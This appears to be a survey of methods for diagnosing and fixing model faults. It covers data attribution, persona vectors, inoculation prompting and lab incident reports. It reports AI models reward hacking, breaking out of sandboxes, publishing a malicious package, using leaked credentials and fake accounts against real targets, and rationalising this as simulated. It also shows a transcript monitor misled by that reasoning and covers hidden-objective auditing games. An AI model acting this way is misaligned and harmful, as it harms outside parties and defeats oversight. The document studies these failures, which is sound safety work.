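Developers can also change a model's training data instead of its internals. The team with the cow classifier did this after finding the cause just by looking through its photographs. Nobody can read the hundreds of millions of passages in a pretraining collection, so researchers have built tools to estimate which of them led to a behaviour. The usual alternative is a filter that takes little compute and keeps only text that looks good.

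### How influence functions work

Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate how removing a training example would change a model, without retraining it. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning.

Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss, or error, on example $z$ of a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters after training. If a training example $z$ counted slightly more, the loss on a test example would change at the rate

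$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Each $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss on one example. $H$ measures how sharply the average training loss curves, and so how much the loss on the other examples rises when the parameters change. A training example with positive influence increases the test loss. Removing one of $n$ examples changes the test loss by about $-I/n$.

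Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$, its estimate of how many minutes a delivery takes. It learns from 100 past deliveries that average 30 minutes, with the loss $\tfrac12(z-\theta)^2$. Then $\hat\theta$ is 30, the gradient for any delivery is $30 - z$, and $H$ is 1. A new delivery takes 20 minutes, so its loss is 50 and its gradient is 10. One training record was mistyped as 130 minutes instead of 30, so its gradient is −100. Its influence on the new delivery's loss is $-10 \times (-100) = 1{,}000$, so removing it should lower that loss by about $1{,}000/100 = 10$. Retraining without it lowers the estimate to 28.99 and the loss to 40.4, a drop of 9.6.

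For a large network, $H$ is too big to compute, so Koh and Liang showed how to approximate the calculation without it. They tested the approximation on a small image network that hadn't finished training, although the theory assumes training is complete. The predicted and actual effects of removing examples still had a correlation of 0.86.

Koh and Liang trained a model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. They first removed 20 of the 24 young children from the data, leaving four, three of whom had returned. The model then made mistakes about many other children. Its coefficients didn't reveal the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature for being a child. But for the prediction about one misjudged child, those four training examples were 30 to 40 times as influential as any others.

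The researchers had planted this fault, and a developer could have found it more easily by noticing that the errors were mostly about children and then counting the children in the training data. In another test, the team reversed 10% of the labels in a spam email dataset and simulated a person checking emails one by one. Checking the most influential emails first repaired the data faster than a stronger baseline, which was to start with the emails on which the model had the highest loss.

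Different attribution methods can also give different results for the same model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that some methods estimate what would happen if developers reshuffled the data and retrained, while others estimate how much each example influenced one particular model. These estimates can differ because examples that come later in training have more influence on the finished model.

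### Choosing demonstrations for a robot

Robots often learn by imitating human demonstrations. Even successful demonstrations can make the robot worse, for instance by showing a method that works only under certain conditions. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) used influence functions to find such demonstrations. They ran the trained robot repeatedly and estimated how much each demonstration had encouraged each of the robot's actions. For each demonstration, they then added the influences from successful runs and subtracted those from failed runs.

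On a simulated task that needs two robot arms, a model trained on fewer than 33% of the 300 demonstrations beat the official version of the same kind of model, with a tenth of its parameters. This result came from the variant that combined influence with a rule of thumb about the quality of demonstrations. How much data could be removed depended on the task. On one of the other two simulated tasks, removing almost any demonstration made the robot worse, while on the other, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough.

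A test with a real robot gives better evidence about causes. The robot had to take a book from a shelf by pulling it sideways, or upright if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, a white background appeared more often with the sideways pull. With a white background, the robot often pulled sideways when it shouldn't have, and it succeeded in 44% of trials. After Agia and colleagues removed the demonstrations that their method identified as causing the failures, it succeeded in 84%. Each figure comes from only 25 trials, but a difference this large is unlikely to be luck.

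The test also included a method that uses only outcomes, training a classifier to tell successful runs from failed ones. The classifier seemed to link failure to the stacked book, which was there whenever the robot failed, and not to the background that caused the failure. Estimating causes clearly worked better here than sorting by outcomes. However, the researchers had arranged the misleading background themselves, and the influence scores only rank demonstrations, so a person has to look at the ranking to work out that the background is the cause. The variant behind the 33% result barely helped on this task, because its quality rule favoured the smoother sideways pull.

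### Pretraining text

Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DsDm*, applied attribution to pretraining. They divided a standard web collection into 217 million passages and used small models to estimate a number $w_i$ for each passage, its effect on the loss on some target tasks. The predicted loss after training on a selection $S$ is

$$\hat L(S) = \sum_{i\in S} w_i$$

so the best selection consists of the passages with the lowest $w_i$. With three target tasks, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the selected text did as well, averaged over 15 tests, as a larger one trained on random text with twice the computation. The gains were mostly in reading comprehension and world knowledge, which two of the target tasks also cover.

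Engstrom and colleagues also tried the usual classifier, which selects text resembling Wikipedia, books and other respected sources. It did no better than choosing at random. But attribution often selected passages that looked worthless, such as an advertisement for sofas in Toronto and a dictionary entry that broke down into repeating one phrase. Attribution estimates which text helps but doesn't give a reason that a developer could apply to a different collection, so it has some of the limits of unguided search.

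*DataComp-LM* (2024) reports a large comparison of ways to filter web text. The best filter was a simple classifier that looks only at words and pairs of words. The team trained it on 200,000 ordinary web pages and 200,000 examples of good text, which were answers to instructions and popular posts from a forum where people explain things simply. It beat several more elaborate methods, including asking a language model to judge each page.

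The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Engstrom and colleagues' classifier selected text like Wikipedia, whereas the winning *DataComp-LM* classifier selected explanations and answers. Most of the *DataComp-LM* team's experiments with this classifier were about which examples of good text to use, so the team seems to have found the right ones largely by trial and error. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) rebuilt the classifier and found that it tended to reject news articles, apparently because they weren't in the form of questions and answers.

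Two later studies compared attribution directly with another simple classifier, which scores how educational a page is. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gave every method the same training setup. *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested its own method on text that *DataComp-LM*'s pipeline had already filtered. Both included MATES, which trains a small model to predict each document's influence. Higher scores are better. The two studies used different tests, so scores are comparable only within a study.

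| Test | Random choice | Educational classifier | MATES | Group influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues, early in training | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.8 | Not tested |
| Jiao and colleagues, later in training | 49.8 | 50.6 | 50.1 | Not tested |
| Yu and colleagues, 412 million parameters | 21.4 | 21.8 | 22.3 | 23.5 |
| Yu and colleagues, 1.4 billion parameters | 29.5 | 29.3 | 30.3 | 30.7 |

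The first study's results were roughly tied, and each model trained on the selected text for only 200 steps. A more direct attribution method, which compares gradients, needed 11 times as much computation and, later in training, did no better than an ordinary keyword search.

In the second study, attribution did better. Yu and colleagues estimated the influence of documents in groups, because a useful document may add little once a similar one is included. Their method beat random choice by 10% for the smaller model but only 4% for the larger. The classifier may have done poorly because an earlier one had already removed most of the bad text, in which case attribution can still help after simple filtering. But attribution took extra computation, about 14% for the smaller model and 7% for the larger, which the team could have used for more training.

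Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that researchers should count such costs, including the cost of finding the explanation. They argue that a ranking of documents is useful only for the training run it was made for, whereas an explanation of why some documents help can be tested on new text. They accept that their position fails if rules derived from attribution don't beat cheap filters at the same total cost. Nobody seems to have made that comparison yet.

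Matlin and colleagues' main example comes from Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), who tried to make a small language model less toxic. Removing the 10% of training documents with the highest influence scores for toxicity reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. The scores reflected common words that toxic and harmless text share and odd words in harmless text, as well as passages that really were toxic. Coalson's team corrected for the shared and odd words and penalised only small clusters of words, about 2% of the text. Toxicity then fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level, with little loss of fluency.

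Here the explanation clearly led to the fix, because the obvious fix had failed and the reason it failed suggested a better one. But faults that are visible in the text are usually easier to find by reading the text, so a simple classifier that flags individual toxic words might have done as well. Matlin and colleagues say that this remains open. Jiao and colleagues give some reason to think it could. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones and tried to find them. WildGuard, a classifier that reads only the text, scored about 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One of the better attribution methods scored 0.70 on a small model, and only 0.52 when the harmless examples included polite refusals of toxic requests.

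### Persona vectors

Some training examples cause a fault without showing it openly. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used a model's internal activity to look for such examples. Their system takes a description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and has a language model write some instructions that encourage the trait and others that discourage it. The trait's persona vector, $v$, is the difference between the average internal activity of the model being studied under the two sets of instructions.

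To check a training set, the researchers measure how far its answers lie along $v$ and subtract the same measurement for the model's own answers to the same prompts. A large positive difference predicts that training on the set will strengthen the trait. The subtraction is necessary because a sycophantic answer teaches the model nothing new if the model would already have answered that way.

The predictions were fairly accurate, and the method flagged examples that a language model reading the text had missed. Requests for romantic role-play were associated with sycophancy, and answers to vague questions were associated with made-up facts. Filtering by the visible text alone would therefore have been slightly less effective, though it would have caught the obvious cases.

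Chen, Arditi and colleagues also used the vectors during training. They added $v$ to the model's activity while it trained on the bad data, which pushed the model towards the unwanted trait, and stopped adding $v$ afterwards. If the steering already supplies the trait, the model can fit the data without changing its parameters to produce the trait. The trained models showed much less of the trait, and they kept their general abilities better than models that the researchers steered away from it after training. The explanation came first here, because researchers are unlikely to try reducing a trait by pushing the model towards it without a reason to expect this to work. Concept ablation fine-tuning uses a related idea but removes the direction instead of adding it.

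### Inoculation prompting

Developers can get a similar effect with only a written instruction. In October 2025, two teams, one led by Daniel Tan and the other by Nevan Wichers, published a method called inoculation prompting. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and they leave it out when people use the model.

Tan's team showed the effect with training answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English. The instruction already made the model answer in Spanish, so training put little pressure on it to change its usual language. Filtering couldn't have done this, because every answer was in Spanish and removing those answers would have left no data.

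The same reasoning may explain emergent misalignment. A malicious assistant would write insecure code for a user who didn't ask for it, so a model trained on such examples can fit them all by becoming malicious. If the prompt asks for malicious behaviour, the model can fit the examples without changing its character. Tan's team found that inoculation greatly reduced the wider misalignment.

Tan's team could explain afterwards why giving users a good reason to want insecure code had prevented the problem in Betley's experiments, but they hadn't predicted it. The explanation led to a new prediction, which is better evidence for it. If inoculation works by accounting for the behaviour in advance, then instructions that bring out the behaviour more strongly before training should protect better during training. Wichers and colleagues found that they do, and developers can use this to choose an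 instruction without training a model on each candidate.

### Auditing preference data

Most of these experiments used small datasets with a deliberately added fault. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) looked for faults in Dolci, a public dataset that developers use for post-training. In part of Dolci, each prompt comes with a chosen answer, marked as better, and a rejected one. Training makes the model more likely to give answers like the chosen ones and less likely to give answers like the rejected ones.

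The team used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were more active in either the chosen or the rejected answers. They grouped related features and had a language model describe each group. They treated each group as a prediction of what a model would learn from the data. To test these predictions, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data and measured how the same features changed in its answers. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation across the whole dataset and 58% for particular kinds of prompt.

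Some of the findings were surprising for a dataset in regular use. Many chosen answers complied with unsafe requests, and the model did refuse fewer harmful requests after training. Answers to speculative physics questions tended to flatter the user. Other examples encouraged the model to recognise well-known tests, or to add links, nearly always invented, to answers on sensitive subjects.

Bhalla and colleagues then tried several ways to stop the model learning these things, including filtering, steering and inoculation prompting. The most reliable for safety was reward shaping, which subtracts a penalty for the unwanted concept from the reward:

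$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

Here $r$ is the original reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $s$ measures how strongly the answer expresses the concept, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If an answer has a reward of 5 and a concept score of 3, a $\lambda$ of 1 reduces its reward to 2. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Filtering can at best stop a model from learning from the bad examples, while a larger $\lambda$ can make the model express the concept less than it did before training.

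In these experiments, the team used the explanation to choose the target but found the method by trial and error. All four methods they compared should work according to the same theory, which is that something other than a lasting change to the model must account for the unwanted concept. In practice, their results differed a lot. Inoculation prompting did not consistently improve safety, and the team dropped it from that comparison. Steering the chosen answers also worked poorly, but steering the rejected ones worked better.

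The method was least successful on the faults that would have been hardest to find without it. For physics flattery, dubious fan fiction, recognising tests and invented links, the best fix reduced the behaviour on average, but only the improvement on links was statistically significant. The fan fiction case shows why, because training still strengthened the behaviour after the team removed the relevant examples from the preference data. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in data from an earlier stage of training, so their diagnosis of the preference data was correct but did not fully explain the model's behaviour.

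A simpler audit would have found some of these faults. Emojis and bold text in the chosen answers are easy to count, and a safety classifier would probably have flagged answers that complied with harmful requests. A developer seems less likely to think of checking for flattery about physics in particular. The main advantage of the features is therefore that they can suggest problems nobody thought to look for, though a language model asked to compare the pairs might suggest many of them too.

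### Training on reasons

A developer who finds that a model behaves badly in some situation can simply train it on good behaviour in that situation. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well this works on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). One test put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could misbehave. Training on cases much like the test improved the model's score on it, but the model's behaviour did not improve in separate audits.

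Other kinds of training transferred better. Training the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on the test to almost zero, even though the test is quite different because the model itself must decide what to do. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why.

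One explanation is that a model trained on near-copies learns what to do in that kind of scene, while a model trained on reasons learns something that applies elsewhere. This is plausible and fits the results of inoculation prompting, where the context of an example also affects how broadly the model applies what it learns. But it is a general idea about training, not a diagnosis of what went wrong inside these models. The successful datasets also differed from the near-copies in subject and style, so the reasoning they contained may not account for the whole difference in results. Anthropic's interpretability team still wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly.

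The experiment is stronger evidence about how to choose between fixes. A developer who looked only at the failing outputs and corrected them would produce near-copies of the test. That fix would have looked like a success if the fictional dilemmas had been the only measure, and only the separate audits showed that it wasn't.

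## What laboratories report about repairing deployed models

Laboratories usually have to stop a deployed model's faulty behaviour before anyone can explain it. Their reports therefore show what analysis adds under time pressure, which most experiments don't. But laboratories choose which repairs to describe, and they almost never repeat a repair on the same model without the diagnosis to compare the results.

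### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. Users soon posted examples. Two days after the update, OpenAI changed the system prompt and then began restoring the previous version.

The urgent part of the repair didn't need a diagnosis, because restoring an old version removes a new fault whatever its cause. OpenAI published a diagnosis on 2 May, which it called an early assessment. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

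OpenAI also explained why its checks had missed the fault. The standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had given good results. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but no pre-release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI relied on the good results. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems of this kind as grounds for blocking a release.

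Anyone who had seen the flattery could have thought of testing for it. The diagnosis added a reason to be careful about using user ratings as a reward, which could help with later models. Potts found no public sign that studying the model's internals had played a part. For now, Potts would rely mainly on large teams of testers to judge a model's risks, but would also invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

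### Cheating learned in training

Anthropic's 2026 reports discuss causes in more detail. Part of a model's post-training uses scored practice tasks called environments. If the scoring has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it to earn rewards without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

In February, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when nobody had mentioned one. They traced this to training environments whose prompts did include a reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier point.

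Anthropic could discard the training without knowing what caused the model's habits, just as OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o without an explanation. But if Anthropic had resumed training with the same environments, the model would probably have picked up the same habits again, so the diagnosis seems to have helped in a way that a rollback alone could not.

By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated each one only after fixing it. The checks still missed some flaws, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

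To test how much harm such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments it knew were exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and attacked other systems. The model did not misbehave to the same degree before this training. In a later simulation, Anthropic gave models a task they could complete only by attacking a simulated copy of Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

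This is good evidence that training a model on a high concentration of flawed environments can make it dangerous. It is weaker evidence about deployed models, which trained on far fewer of them, because Anthropic didn't report how the behaviour changes with the amount of such training.

### Attacks on real systems

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own models' tests. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents found in that search, and a fourth was discovered in August. In each case a Claude model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had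 given it access.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as a simulation.

In its first diagnosis, in July, Anthropic accepted this reasoning. The incidents seemed to be operational failures in which Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. If so, sealing the test environments and describing them accurately would solve most of the problem.

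Anthropic withdrew this diagnosis in September, after testing it. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgment in only about 1% of its steps. The researchers also replayed the transcript from just before the model committed to the plan, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then acknowledged in 88% of replays, up from 11%, that the target might be real, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. When a line in the output stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model gave up the original route to PyPI every time, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

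The revised diagnosis combined biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue) with recklessness (being willing to risk harm to finish it).

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the attack was allowed. The researchers replayed the transcript with different clues added.

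| Clue added to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 still accessed the real site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A banner on the site stating that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The two models did similar things for different reasons, so anyone who looked only at their actions could easily have given both the same fix. Opus 4.7 mainly lacked information about what was off limits. Reminding Mythos 5 of the rules also helped, but the effect faded quickly. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its turn, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since. These runs lasted 10 hours or more, so an instruction at the start would probably not be enough.

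Anthropic now asks outside testers to state in every prompt what is off limits and to monitor each run as it happens. The replays help explain why testers need to do both, but they may not have led to these rules, because Anthropic announced them on 31 August, while the full investigation was still going on.

Studying the models' internals contributed less. The researchers used natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's internal activity into text, and found weak signs that Mythos 5 was less sure of its claims than it sounded. They considered this evidence less reliable than the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions. None of the announced changes seems to depend on it.

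The analysis was most useful for finding a weakness in Anthropic's monitoring. One of its monitors, a language model that checks transcripts afterwards, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When the researchers hid the written reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about 50%. The monitor too had accepted the claims in that reasoning that everything was simulated.

Permanently hiding the reasoning from the monitor would be a mistake, because in another incident the monitor needed it. An internal research model had attacked outside systems, and the monitor caught this only because the model admitted in its reasoning that it might have done harm. A developer who had studied only the Mythos 5 incident might have hidden the reasoning, fixing that problem but missing cases like this one. Checking each transcript both with and without the reasoning would probably cover both cases,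 but it would take more computation and raise more false alarms.

### Looking for the cause in training

Anthropic also looked for the source of the biased reasoning. In its training records, it found mild forms in about 2–4% of episodes. In the most common form, the model broke a rule, reasoning that the tests wouldn't check. In Mythos 5, the habit fell from 3.4% of episodes early in training to 2.0% late in training, whereas it should have become more common if training had been rewarding it. Anthropic found no single root cause.

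Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 looked important afterwards. Training for the first version included some early alignment environments, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Weak evidence suggested that these environments made the model lazy. Training for the second version left them out and penalised unnecessary questions to the user. This version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

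Anthropic now thinks that leaving the environments out was a mistake, and that they probably did little to cause the laziness. If so, the company misdiagnosed a minor fault and so removed a protection against a serious one. The error was also harder to see because the company had changed two things at once, and the second version could have become more usable just by asking fewer questions.

A later experiment supports this view. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its reinforcement learning and continued training it with a wider range of alignment environments. The copy's average bias score fell from 5.2 to 2.8, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is the most biased. The released Mythos 5 scored 4.1.

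Both models came from the same starting point, which makes this a closer comparison than laboratories usually report. It is better evidence that the fix worked than that the diagnosis was right, because rewarding a model for accepting failure might reduce biased reasoning whatever caused it. The experiment also used more kinds of environment than Anthropic had left out, so it doesn't measure how much harm the omission did.

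### Whether newer models are better

Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents and tested its other models in them. In one, the model faced a capture-the-flag task that it couldn't solve within the rules. Severely harmful actions there were ones such as breaking into another company's system or deceiving a person. In another simulation, the model could finish an ordinary coding job only by crossing the boundary of its sandbox.

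| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic's newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better on severe harm than Mythos 5, the model Anthropic mainly compares them with. But Mythos 5 was unusually bad on this measure, and the newest models did no better than most of the older ones. Some older models may have done less harm because they were less capable. The improvement is more convincing for models leaving the sandbox, and the newest models had the lowest scores of all on a separate test of biased reasoning.

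Anthropic attributes the decline in biased reasoning to training changes that it made for reasons other than its diagnosis of the incidents. It had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before its investigation. Earlier analysis may have contributed, because Anthropic suspects that repairing the flawed environments helped, but it has not tested this by training one of the newer models without the repairs.

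The gains may also be smaller than they look. In the capture-the-flag simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. A model that recognises tests could also behave better in them than in real use.

The same problem came up in a separate incident, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they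 disagree about why newer models behaved better. The cause could be better training or greater awareness of being tested. If it is awareness, developers have less reason to expect the same good behaviour in real use.

Outsiders can check some of this. AISI published its own report on its incident, and Anthropic agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, access to staff and transcripts for the other four incidents. But neither organisation can provide the missing comparison with a version of Mythos 5.1 trained without the changes.

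### Containment first, explanation later

In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had, among other things, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes these cases as much less severe than the attacks. The company still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which prevents such actions there whatever their cause.

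OpenAI had responded in a similar way in July, after staff tried out a model built for very long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. It also improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more control before restoring limited access. Examining the failures clearly shaped the response, but OpenAI made these changes together, so it is hard to say which of them mattered.

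### Two teams change direction

Cases like these have changed what interpretability researchers at the large companies work on. Google DeepMind's team announced its move to "pragmatic interpretability" in December 2025. In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, cites an early example from Anthropic as one reason for the move. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction in its internal activity that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it, misbehaviour reappeared in about 8% of cases.

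The researchers had repaired the test rather than the model, but this was still useful because a developer who trusted the 0% figure would have seen nothing to fix. They also did this without fully understanding how the model works. The same approach might help with the disagreement between Anthropic and AISI.

Nanda and colleagues now want researchers to check their progress on a proxy task, a measurable problem on which success should make them more confident that they are getting closer to the real goal. They regret judging sparse autoencoders in 2024 mostly by how accurately the tool reconstructed a model's activity with few active features. They learned little about whether the tool was useful from better scores on that measure, and far more once they tried practical tasks.

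Anthropic's team described its change of direction on 3 December 2026. Lindsey cites the recent incidents as one reason, because investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The next investigation could be harder, because Anthropic's researchers relied mostly on written reasoning to investigate Mythos 5, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

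Lindsey notes that alignment training can generalise poorly. For example, attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow settings. The September investigation, however, had cited the decline in biased reasoning as an example of alignment training that generalised well, and concluded that current methods could probably deal with the faults behind the incidents. Both can be true, because only some training generalises. But if developers can't tell in advance which training will, a model that passes a replica of the last incident may still fail in the next one. That makes finding root causes more valuable, and Anthropic's failure to find one for Mythos 5 more worrying.

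The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to this kind of work. It argues that researchers who study internals do extra work but must compete on the same measures as researchers who don't. Only projects that win on those measures continue, so better scores gradually become the only progress that counts, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works. The post's example is the natural language autoencoder. Nobody can trace a given sentence in its explanations to the part of the model's activity that led to it, and the explanations can describe reasoning that never took place.

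Despite this weakness, Anthropic used the same tool to investigate Mythos 5. Its researchers counted the results as meaningful only when a different method pointed to the same concept. This check guards against some invented explanations, but the results were still too weak to establish what the model had believed.

Nanda and colleagues answer the wider objection by arguing that researchers easily fool themselves without an outside check. They still accept curiosity-driven work, as long as researchers occasionally test it against a concrete task. Their experience with sparse autoencoders supports their argument, because the measures that misled the team were meant to track understanding.

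The post recommends committing either to understanding a model or to improving a score. Investigations of root causes don't require that choice, because a diagnosis predicts what will happen when someone changes the supposed cause. Anthropic's researchers expected that evidence of a real business wouldn't stop Opus 4.7, and the replays confirmed this. The objection is stronger against research that doesn't yet yield such predictions, including the attempt to explain a whole model, which both teams have now made a lower priority.

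## Trials that compare ways of searching for a fix

To test whether an explanation helps, researchers can give the same faulty model to several people or AI agents and show the explanation to only some of them. Laboratories' reports lack this comparison. Most such trials have measured whether explanations help find a fault. A large study from August 2026 measured repairs but didn't vary the explanation.

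### People judging faulty classifiers

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the model's answers, and heat maps marking the parts of each photograph that most affected the answer. They rated how likely they were to recommend selling the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One model was sound, and the researchers had given each of the others one of four faults.

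One faulty model relied on the background of the picture. Its median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the kind of heat map, compared with 3 or 4 for the sound model. Most testers noticed that the heat maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but this left them unsure about the model rather than convinced that it was faulty, and some still recommended it. They rejected the other faulty models more firmly, mainly because those models' answers were visibly wrong.

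Every tester saw heat maps, so the study can't show how people would have done without them. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) added that comparison in a larger study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves. Some saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw heat maps, a ranking of the most influential training examples, or the results of a concept test, which measures how much an answer depends on something the user names, such as stripes. The researchers warned a randomly chosen group that the models might rely on a false cue.

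Of the explanations, only the concept test helped people detect the false cue, and only when they had the warning and the cue was visible. It did not help when the cue was a slight blur, which is hard to see. These explanations were therefore better for confirming a suspicion than for raising one. A developer who already suspects that the model relies on the background can also test this directly, by pasting a cow onto a sand background.

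*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may reveal unknown false cues, and proposes a way to score explanation methods on how well they do so. But a method can reveal a cue and still not help. In the 2020 study, testers noticed the odd heat maps and recommended the model anyway. Both user studies also asked for a rating without stating the consequences of selling a bad model, and Hullman warns that such results are hard to interpret when participants don't know how researchers will score their answers.

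### The auditing game

Experts with better tools have done better. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the systems that reward models during training, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the hidden objective. According to Szablewski and colleagues, inspecting the features of a sparse autoencoder was one of the techniques that worked.

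The fourth team had neither the model's parameters nor its training data. That suggests access to at least one of them helped, but a single team is very little evidence, and because it lacked both, we can't tell which mattered. Sheshadri and colleagues note that in a similar game about models that deliberately underperform on tests, access to the models' outputs alone was not enough to identify them.

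Finding a fault can be a large part of fixing it. Unguided search works by improving a score, and developers cannot score a fault they have not noticed. Knowing a model's hidden objective is also more useful than knowing one bad answer, because developers can use the objective to predict other bad answers and test for them.

But the teams in the game only had to report what they found, not repair the model. The organisers could have removed the fault by leaving out the training that planted it. With a fault that nobody planted, developers may know exactly what the model does wrong and still have no good way to change it. Developers can also act on a fault before they fully understand it, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o before it had a full explanation.

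### AI agents with and without interpretability tools

A person can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country's interests, and trained the copies not to admit to them. They used four combinations of training methods for each behaviour, which produced 56 models. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The table shows how often at least one guess was right.

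| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with many prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with many prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
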